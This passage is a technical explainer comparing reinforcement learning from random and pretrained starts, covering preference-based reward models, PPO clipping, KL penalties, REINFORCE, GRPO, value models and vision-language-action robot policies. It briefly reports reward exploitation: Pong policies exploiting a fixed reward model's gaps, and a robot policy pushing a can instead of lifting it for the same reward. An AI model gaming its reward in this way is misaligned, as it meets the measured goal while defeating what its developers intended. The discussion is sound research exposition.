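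$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.995, a reward 200 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

A random policy soon drops the pole, but some random episodes last longer than others, so it has something to learn from straight away. RLHF for language differs on almost every point:

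| | Control | RLHF for language |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | Random weights | A pretrained model, usually after SFT |
| State | Positions and speeds, or a game screen | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | A push, a joint movement or a button | One token, or the whole answer |
| Transitions | Physics or game rules set the next state | The new token joins the text; the next prompt comes from a dataset |
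| Reward | Often after every step | Usually once, for the finished answer |
| Exploration | Random actions have to hit on something useful | Sampling from answers the model already finds plausible |

If the whole answer counts as one action, an episode in the right-hand column lasts one step. Vision-language-action models fit neither column because they control robots but start from pretrained weights.

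### Preferences with a random start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in which better things happened. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each clip as the sum of the rewards for its steps. One judgement about a robot clip therefore helped set separate rewards for 15 to 60 steps.

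The policy and the reward model were both small networks without pretraining. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rest came from the policy as it improved. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons, the policy for the game Qbert never got past the first level.

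In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. A car that moves at random rarely overtakes another, so the score gives an untrained policy little to learn from. The people comparing clips favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy partial credit.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of them at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policies exploited the gaps. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

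The method has no reference model. A KL penalty towards the starting policy would have pulled the robots back towards random movement. Christiano and colleagues did give their policies a small entropy bonus to keep them exploring. As with DPO without a reference, rewarding entropy amounts to penalising the distance from a policy that treats all actions alike, so in a sense that policy was their reference, though it contained no knowledge.

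New comparisons served the reference's other purpose, which is to limit how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. If the policy found a behaviour that the reward model overrated, people would soon see clips of it and could rate it lower. A developer who trains against a fixed reward model doesn't get this correction and so depends more on the reference.

### Exploring before the first comparison

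Clips of a randomly moving robot are hard to tell apart, so the first comparisons carry little information. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the policy explore before anyone judged it. For the first 10,000 steps, it earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \big\| s_t - s_t^{k} \big\|$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those the policy has already visited. A state earns 0.69 if this neighbor is 2 units away and −2.3 if it is 0.1 units away. PEBBLE then collects comparisons and trains a reward model on them. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for the policy's old experience so that training can reuse it.

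On three walking and running tasks, 1,400 comparisons were enough for PEBBLE to match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of Christiano's method that used PPO performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. A program made all these comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no human error.

Exploration accounts for only part of the advantage. On a task with a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards considerably improved the results by itself, and adding exploration improved them further. Adding exploration to the PPO version helped on two of the three tasks.

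Like good coverage in a language model checkpoint, this stage provides different behaviours to choose between when feedback is given later. But pretraining on text also shows a model what competent people write. A robot that has only explored behaves in more varied ways than a random one, but it hasn't seen anyone do the task.

### Update limits and the distance from a reference

A policy in reinforcement learning produces its own training data, so one bad update can also spoil the next batch. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO and the algorithm that trained Christiano's robots, limits how much the policy can change in each update:

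$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho\, A\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)\big] \le \delta, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The policy that collected the latest data is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the advantage $A$ is how much better an action turned out than expected. TRPO relies on second-order optimisation, which *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes as prohibitively expensive at scale. PPO approximates the limit by clipping the ratio:

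$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A\big)\big]$$

Setting ε to 0.2 gives the usual 20% ceiling on increases.

This limit differs from the KL penalty in RLHF, although TRPO's limit is also a KL divergence. The limit is measured from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is updated with every batch, while the penalty is measured from the reference, which stays fixed. Suppose a one-token answer starts at a probability of 10%. If each batch raises its current probability by the full 20%, it reaches 89% after 12 batches, and clipping does not prevent this. Now suppose the answer's reward is 0.2 higher than that of every alternative, and β is 0.1. The probability that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is then 45%, however long training lasts. The penalty does not stop a single large update from overshooting that value.

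In the extreme case of TR-DPO, where the reference moves to the current policy after every update, the penalty would act as a kind of limit on the size of each update.

Clipping is also a crude substitute for TRPO's limit because PPO estimates the change in the policy from only the token it sampled, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the ratio is 1.5 and clipping applies, although hardly any probability has moved. A fall from 99% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.81, which is not clipped, even though 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. This matters more in language than in CartPole because a vocabulary contains many thousands of rare tokens.

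### What a strong start changes

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested how much of PPO is necessary when the policy is already pretrained. They trained Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B to hold helpful and harmless conversations, and also trained Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. Each policy and its reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

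Ahmadian and colleagues also tested how much PPO should rely on its value model, or critic, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. The setting λ controls this reliance. At λ = 0, PPO scores each token by how much the prediction changes one token later, and at λ = 1, by the reward the finished answer receives. The predictions vary less than actual rewards, but their errors bias the updates. They tried λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the policy earned more reward at each higher value.

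REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, dispenses with both clipping and the value model. It can treat a whole answer as one action and update the policy in the direction

$$\big(R(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, and the baseline $b$ is the average of past rewards. A variant called RLOO samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with answers from the datasets, which gave these win rates:

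| Method | Pythia, summaries | Pythia, conversation | Llama, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE, each token an action | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, whole answer an action | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that REINFORCE beats PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%. But in their table of win rates, the lead is 2.8 to 20.3 points for the version that treats each token as an action and 3.1 to 23.3 points for the version that treats the whole answer as one action. The largest gap may partly reflect a poor PPO run. In the Llama conversations, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for whole-answer REINFORCE and 104 for DPO.

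Their explanation is that pretraining and SFT concentrate probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes the updates less noisy. A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. For one sampled token, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has an expected squared length of

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, this is almost exactly 1. If it puts 95% on one token and scatters the rest, it is about 0.1. With rewards of the same size, the pretrained model's updates therefore have about a tenth of the variance, and a value model has less noise to remove.

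The same concentration limits exploration, since the policy rarely tries anything else. Training can also damage what the policy already does well. Ahmadian and colleagues kept the KL penalty in all these methods and call it crucial, because the text loses coherence without it.

The study did not include training from a weak starting point. Its contrast with weak starting points relies on earlier studies in which REINFORCE failed from random or weak ones, and those studies also differed in other ways.

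### Instability with a pretrained start

Later experiments show that training from a pretrained model can still need limits on policy updates. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on the Countdown number game using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) without a KL penalty. When they made two updates per batch and removed clipping, training became unstable within 300 steps.

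With only one update per batch, clipping has no effect, because the policy still equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$ when the update begins, so the ratio is 1. In that setting, GRPO improved at first, then drifted far from the starting model and collapsed within 800 steps. A small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. A related method with neither clipping nor ratios also collapsed unless the KL penalty was strong enough.

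The KL penalty may explain much of the disagreement with Ahmadian and colleagues, who used one throughout. A pretrained policy may need less protection from large updates if a penalty keeps it near its starting point. But the two studies also used different rewards and step sizes. Dr. GRPO, a variant that takes smaller steps because it does not divide by the spread of rewards in a group, stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping.

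Zhang and colleagues also warn that concentrated probability is dangerous. The same small change in a token's probability produces about 13 times as much KL divergence in the policy when the token starts at 98% as when it starts at 50%. Their method, LGPO, therefore skips answers whose tokens have an average probability above roughly 86%. The method remained stable with one update per batch.

Agent training creates another need for update limits. Long tasks vary in duration, so developers often let some machines generate answers while others update the weights. The answers then come from slightly outdated policies. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent methods that clip or discard tokens whose probability has changed too much since they were generated.

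### Value models in longer tasks

An agent that works in a computer terminal is closer to the control setting than a chatbot is, because its commands change the environment, the results affect what it should do next, and one reward may have to cover dozens of turns. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO, which has no value model, in more than 1,200 training runs.

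The experiments included two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a simulated cheetah run, with a single reward at the end of each episode. They also included training Qwen2.5 3B on math problems and Qwen3.5 4B on terminal tasks. The table shows how many episodes or answers per update GRPO needed to match a version of PPO that relied moderately on its value model.

| Task | Maximum length | Batch size at which GRPO caught up |
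|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 steps | 4, the smallest tested |
| Pendulum | 25 steps | 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 steps | 65,536 |
| Cheetah | 5 steps | 16 |
| Cheetah | 25 steps | 16,384 |
| Cheetah | 200 steps | Not by 65,536 |
| Math | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 |
| Terminal | 65,536 tokens | 2,048 |

The pendulum results weaken the idea that a value model is unnecessary only when training starts from a strong policy. Those policies were small networks without pretraining, yet GRPO, which has no value model, performed best at every batch size when episodes lasted five steps. Short episodes and large batches can also keep noise low enough to train without a value model.

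A strong start may still help. GRPO caught up at a batch size of 1,024 on math, where answers can be thousands of tokens long, but it never caught up on the 200-step cheetah task. This fits Ahmadian's explanation, since a pretrained model is nearly certain of many of its tokens. However, the tasks differ in too many other ways to establish that the strong start explains the difference.

Wei and colleagues explain the role of batch size by measuring how closely an update points in the ideal direction. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the expected agreement is about

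$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the agreement that remains when the batch is so large that noise no longer matters. A value model usually lowers $\nu$, but its errors also lower $c$. Suppose PPO has a $c$ of 0.8 and a $\nu$ of 500, while GRPO has a $c$ of 1 and a $\nu$ of 4,000. At a batch size of 256, PPO scores 0.47 and GRPO 0.25. At 16,384, PPO scores 0.79 and GRPO 0.90. In the cheetah task, GRPO's measured noise rose from 144 with 5 steps to 4,032 with 200.

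On the terminal tasks, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512. PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512, and used 91 processor hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, the two methods tied, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less compute.

These results probably make value models look better than they are. Wei and colleagues trained their value models before the policy began to learn, and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the tests that would grade the task. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting.

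Other researchers have changed what the value model predicts or replaced the model entirely. *Turn-PPO* (2025) estimates value once per turn instead of once per token, and reports that the value model needs a higher learning rate than the policy. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns credit to individual steps using statistics from a group of attempts instead of a value model.

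For ordinary preference training on single answers, a developer can reasonably start with RLOO or GRPO and a KL penalty. PPO is worth testing for long agent tasks when each attempt takes a lot of compute and a batch holds only a few hundred attempts. PPO also needs a value model, which is usually another copy of the language model, so choosing it adds a fourth role for the starting checkpoint to fill.

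## Robot policies that start from pretrained models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text. The VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs movements. Developers usually build one in four steps, each with its own choice of checkpoint:

| Step | Training data | Choice of checkpoint |
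|---|---|---|
| Vision-language pretraining | Images and text, mostly from the web | Which vision-language model to build on |
| Robot-data pretraining | Recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot | A released VLA such as OpenVLA or π0.5, or the vision-language model itself if the developer skips this step |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations of the task on the target robot | How many demonstrations to use, and which SFT checkpoint to keep |
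| Reinforcement or preference learning | The policy's own trials, or pairs of stored attempts | The initial policy, and the reference model if there is one |

### How the model outputs actions

An action for a single robot arm is typically seven numbers: six for the change in the gripper's position and orientation, and one for opening or closing it. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the different ways VLAs produce these numbers. OpenVLA divides each number's range into steps and gives each step a token, so it predicts actions the way a language model predicts words. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, computes the numbers directly. Octo and π0 refine random noise into a movement, using methods called diffusion and flow matching.

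A policy's output format limits how it can be trained later, because PPO and DPO both need the probability the policy assigns to an action. *dVLA-RL* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that token outputs provide this probability exactly, while diffusion and flow matching require approximations or workarounds. Its policy fills in hidden action tokens over several rounds. Many orders of filling them in can produce the same action, so Wu, Liu and colleagues train on the probability of the order the policy actually followed.

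A model that computes action values directly also gives the same action every time it sees the same input, so reinforcement learning has no variety to select from. Li, Zuo and colleagues (*SimpleVLA-RL*, 2025) therefore switched OpenVLA-OFT back to generating actions as tokens. They also removed one of its cameras to speed up training. The published checkpoints no longer fitted the changed model, so the team had to repeat the supervised fine-tuning.

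### What the pretrained model contributes

*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared starting points for VLAs while keeping the later training on demonstrations the same. Most of the policies used Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. Policies that started from random weights scored more than 20 points lower on all three simulated benchmarks. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks, success fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. On SimplerBridge, which imitates tests on a real robot arm, it fell from 45.8% to 19.4%.

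They also tried giving the vision-language model extra training before it learned any actions. Some of this consisted of questions about images, in seven categories. Grounding questions ask the model to locate the object that an instruction refers to. Egocentric questions ask about the scene from the robot's own viewpoint, such as what the gripper is holding or could reach. Other extra training used AgiBot-World, a large collection of robot recordings. The third benchmark, RoboCasa, has 24 household tasks for a humanoid robot:

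| Starting model | Success on RoboCasa |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as released | 49.5% |
| After grounding questions, all weights trained | 45.0% |
| After grounding questions, LoRA | 50.4% |
| After grounding and egocentric questions, LoRA | 51.5% |
| After robot recordings, all weights trained | 52.0% |
| After robot recordings, LoRA | 54.0% |
| After grounding and egocentric questions, then robot recordings, LoRA | 55.2% |

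LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen, beat full fine-tuning on the same questions for all three vision-language models tested. Lin and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning overwrites knowledge the policy could have used. They used the same training settings for both methods, which may explain part of the gap, because full fine-tuning often needs a lower learning rate.

Training on an even mixture of all seven question categories gave a score of 49.1%, slightly below that of the untouched model. On SimplerBridge, every category lowered the score of policies with the simpler of two output layers. With the weaker PaliGemma 2 3B, even LoRA lowered scores on RoboCasa. The robot recordings brought a clearer gain, but Lin and colleagues tested them only on RoboCasa, whose two-armed tasks resemble those in AgiBot-World. A developer without a similar test should therefore start from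 the released vision-language model and add robot data before adding questions.

Pretraining on robot data is not always necessary. *VLA-0* (2025) describes a vision-language model that learned to write actions as plain text from 100 demonstrations of each of four real tasks. On average, the model beat SmolVLA, which was pretrained on a large amount of data from the same type of robot. The two policies have different underlying models, so the result doesn't rule out that the robot data helped SmolVLA.

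### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Even a vision-language-action model (VLA) with extensive robot pretraining may never succeed at a new task. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT with group-relative reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They varied how many demonstrations the policy had learned from beforehand. They used tasks from LIBERO, which require one arm, and from RoboTwin 2.0, which require two and vary the clutter, lighting and table height.

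| Benchmark | Demonstrations per task | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, five tasks | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, five tasks | 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, five tasks | 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| LIBERO, four sets of ten tasks | 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO, four sets of ten tasks | 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% |

Without demonstrations, no attempt earned a reward, so training had nothing to reinforce. The number needed depends on the task, and one demonstration on LIBERO helped far more than 100 on RoboTwin. On RoboTwin, 100 demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning did nearly as well as 1,000 demonstrations alone.

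Li and colleagues describe a threshold below which reinforcement learning hardly helps. With 100 demonstrations, it raised the success rate for picking up two bottles only from 1.2% to 4.3%. At a success rate of 1.2%, about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the team discarded the groups without one. But two tasks with similar starting rates improved by very different amounts. Success at moving a can next to a pot rose from 9.4% to 51.6%, while success at placing a phone on a stand rose only from 10.1% to 18.8%. Language models with similar starting success rates also ended up with very different results.

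A checkpoint's success on its own training tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed on nearby ones. *Venture* (2026) examined a released GR00T N1.7 checkpoint that its developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO's ten long tasks. The checkpoint solved those ten and 16 others, but had no success on another 85 LIBERO tasks. *Venture* proposes rewarding the policy for reaching novel situations, much as PEBBLE did for policies that started with random weights.

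Developers can also generate the demonstrations with a script. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a language model revises the path a scripted robot follows until the script succeeds often enough to supply training examples. The policy learns from these examples before reinforcement learning, so no human has to demonstrate the task.

Reinforcement learning may fail to improve a policy even when the policy already succeeds often. *In-Context VLA* (2026) reports that it lowered one policy's success on LIBERO from 90.4% to 87.8%, but raised success from 95.6% to 97.4% after a supervised stage that taught the model to use evidence from outside tools. Unfamiliarity with the tools or unsuitable training settings may explain the drop better than the paper's explanation, a poor starting point. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten has plenty of successes to learn from, and Li and colleagues improved one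 that started at 91.0%.

### Starting from SFT or being guided by it

Demonstrations can be used for fine-tuning as well as to supply the initial weights. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared PPO with SFT on 16,000 demonstrations, using a simulated benchmark for OpenVLA. On unfamiliar objects and tables, PPO overtook SFT after about 400,000 simulator steps and finished 42.6% better. PPO also did better with unfamiliar positions, but the two were about equal when only the visual conditions changed.

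In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) used the same benchmark to test whether demonstrations could make PPO faster. All the policies build on an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on a small set of demonstrations. Ordinary PPO trains a fresh LoRA adapter on top of this model. A second version starts from an adapter already trained with SFT on 2,000 demonstrations. Two guided versions start with a fresh adapter and add to the objective either a penalty for departing from the SFT model or an imitation loss on the demonstrations.

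| Training | Familiar conditions | New actions | New language | New visuals | Average of the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| PPO from SFT, 1 million steps | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% | 69% |
| PPO with imitation loss, 1 million steps | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with reference penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
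| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

The policy that started from SFT began far ahead but improved slowly. It did best with new visuals and worst of the four PPO policies with new actions, where a million steps added only five points to the SFT score. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter closely fitted to the demonstrations is harder to change. With the reference penalty, the policy matched ordinary PPO in half as many steps.

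This penalty works differently from the one in RLHF. With $o$ for what the robot observes, it averages

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

over the situations the policy meets. The reference comes first, so the penalty is large when the policy abandons an action the reference would take. Suppose the reference is equally likely to grasp a cup from the left or the right, and the policy chooses the left 99% of the time. The penalty is 1.61, compared with 0.64 for the RLHF version. The weight on the penalty also falls to zero between steps 100,000 and 300,000. The SFT model therefore acts as a temporary teacher for a policy that starts out less skilled, whereas in RLHF the reference holds back a policy that starts as its copy.

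The results resemble those from language, where heavier SFT often raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. But the SFT here was brief, and Poyarkov and colleagues compare the SFT start only at one million steps, so that start might catch up later. Li and colleagues' policies also started from SFT, and they improved quickly. Li and colleagues trained all the weights and made the policy's choices more random during training, which raised success on long tasks. Either difference could explain why their policies were easier to change.

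The study covers one benchmark, with one or two training runs per method. Lowering the reference penalty's β from 0.6 to 0.1 gave 68% in familiar conditions, less than PPO achieved with no penalty. A penalty that weak should do little harm, so chance differences between runs may be large. A guided run is still worth trying for a developer who has demonstrations and a simulator, since it needs no additional data.

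### Preferences between trajectories

A robot's attempt at a task is a trajectory, a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. Trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO) applies the idea of DPO to pairs of trajectories, usually a success and a failure under the same instruction. It scores a trajectory of $T$ steps by

$$q(\tau) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

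and minimises $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(q(\tau^+) - q(\tau^-))\big)$, where $\tau^+$ is the better trajectory. The reference is a frozen copy of the SFT policy.

If a robot reaches for a cup, grasps it and then drops it, a preference loss over the whole trajectory makes the good movements less likely along with the bad one. In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) therefore split each trajectory into stages, such as reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. They compare two attempts at a stage only if both completed the stage before it. They also subtract a penalty from each stage's score, for instance the gripper's average distance from the object during reaching.

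The cost is meant to favour better attempts, but the formula may partly work against this. The cost depends only on the stored movements, so training cannot lower it. The cost only changes how much weight a pair gets, as the reference margin does in DPO. When the preferred attempt has a much lower cost, the pair gets less weight, as if the model had already partly learned it.

Xu and colleagues then continued with online reinforcement learning, using PPO with a reward for progress within each stage. The table shows average success on two simulated benchmarks:

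| Training | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, SimplerEnv | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.7% | 15.0% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| SFT, then whole-trajectory preferences | 43.9% | 18.0% | 53.6% | 22.6% |
| SFT, then stage preferences | 51.6% | 20.8% | 60.5% | 27.7% |
| SFT, then online RL | 94.6% | 93.4% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| SFT, stage preferences, then online RL | 98.0% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 89.9% |

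Most of the improvement came from online reinforcement learning. Adding the preference stage before it raised success by another 3 to 7 points. The ManiSkill3 experiments used only 50 preference pairs, so a larger set might help more. The progress rewards rely on exact object positions, which a simulator supplies but a real robot has to estimate.

### Forgetting skills the policy has not yet needed

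During fine-tuning, a control policy can lose pretrained skills before it reaches the part of the task that needs them. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that can pick up objects but can't open drawers. Its new task is to open a drawer and then move an object. While it practises on the drawer, it never reaches the object, and the updates to its shared weights erase its ability to pick objects up.

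In one experiment, a simulated arm had to complete four tasks in a row after pretraining on the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights. In the dungeon game NetHack, the pretrained policy imitated an expert program but rarely left the first level. It scored about 5,000 points before fine-tuning and less afterward.

Two remedies penalise the policy for departing from the pretrained one, but they measure the departure on different states. Kickstarting uses the states the policy currently visits, as do Poyarkov and colleagues' reference penalty and the KL penalty in RLHF. It raised the NetHack score to over 10,000. Behavioural cloning uses states stored from pretraining, and with it the arm completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. Kickstarting failed completely on the arm tasks because it made the policy copy a model that had never learned the first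 two.

These policies were not VLAs, and later work suggests that VLAs forget less. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues this for models that learn one task after another. Wołczyk's problem is slightly different because the forgotten skill belongs to the task in training. The type of training also matters. Li and colleagues trained a policy on nine tasks from a LIBERO set and tested it on the tenth. Further SFT often reduced success on the tenth task to zero, while reinforcement learning improved it, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar contrast when it learned to reason.

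Moving between simulation and reality can still cause forgetting. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained policies on real and simulated demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning in simulation with an added imitation loss on the real demonstrations. Removing that loss substantially reduced success on the real robot. When the initial training left out the simulated demonstrations, reinforcement learning had made almost no progress after three million steps.

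### What remains different from language models

A VLA checkpoint is built for particular cameras, joints and action formats, whereas a language checkpoint can attempt any text prompt. The RoboCasa policies output 29 numbers for the arms, hands and waist, so an output layer that produces only seven cannot control that robot. A developer can reuse the vision-language part but needs new demonstrations for a different robot. The choice of robot therefore limits which checkpoints a developer can use, much as licences do for language models.

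Trials also cost more. A language model can write thousands of answers at once, while a robot works in real time, someone has to reset the scene, and a bad movement can cause damage. Most teams therefore run reinforcement learning in simulation. Shi and colleagues measured what this brought on four real tasks, with 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each:

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
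| SFT on real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| SFT on real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then RL in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

They tested only one trained policy per condition, and π0.5 still pushed the correct cube in only 18% of attempts. Offline training is another way to avoid new trials. Gao and colleagues split stored trajectories at the points where the gripper opens or closes, and reward progress towards the end of each segment. The policy then imitates actions more strongly if they led to more progress than expected, and a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss keeps its movements feasible.

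A program can often check whether a robot succeeded without human preferences, at least in simulation, but such a check ignores how the robot did it. After reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues' policy pushed a can to its target instead of lifting it as in every demonstration, and earned the same reward. Pushing is faster, but it would be a poor choice for an open can of soup. A developer who cares how the robot moves still has to include that in the reward, for instance through preferences between successful attempts.
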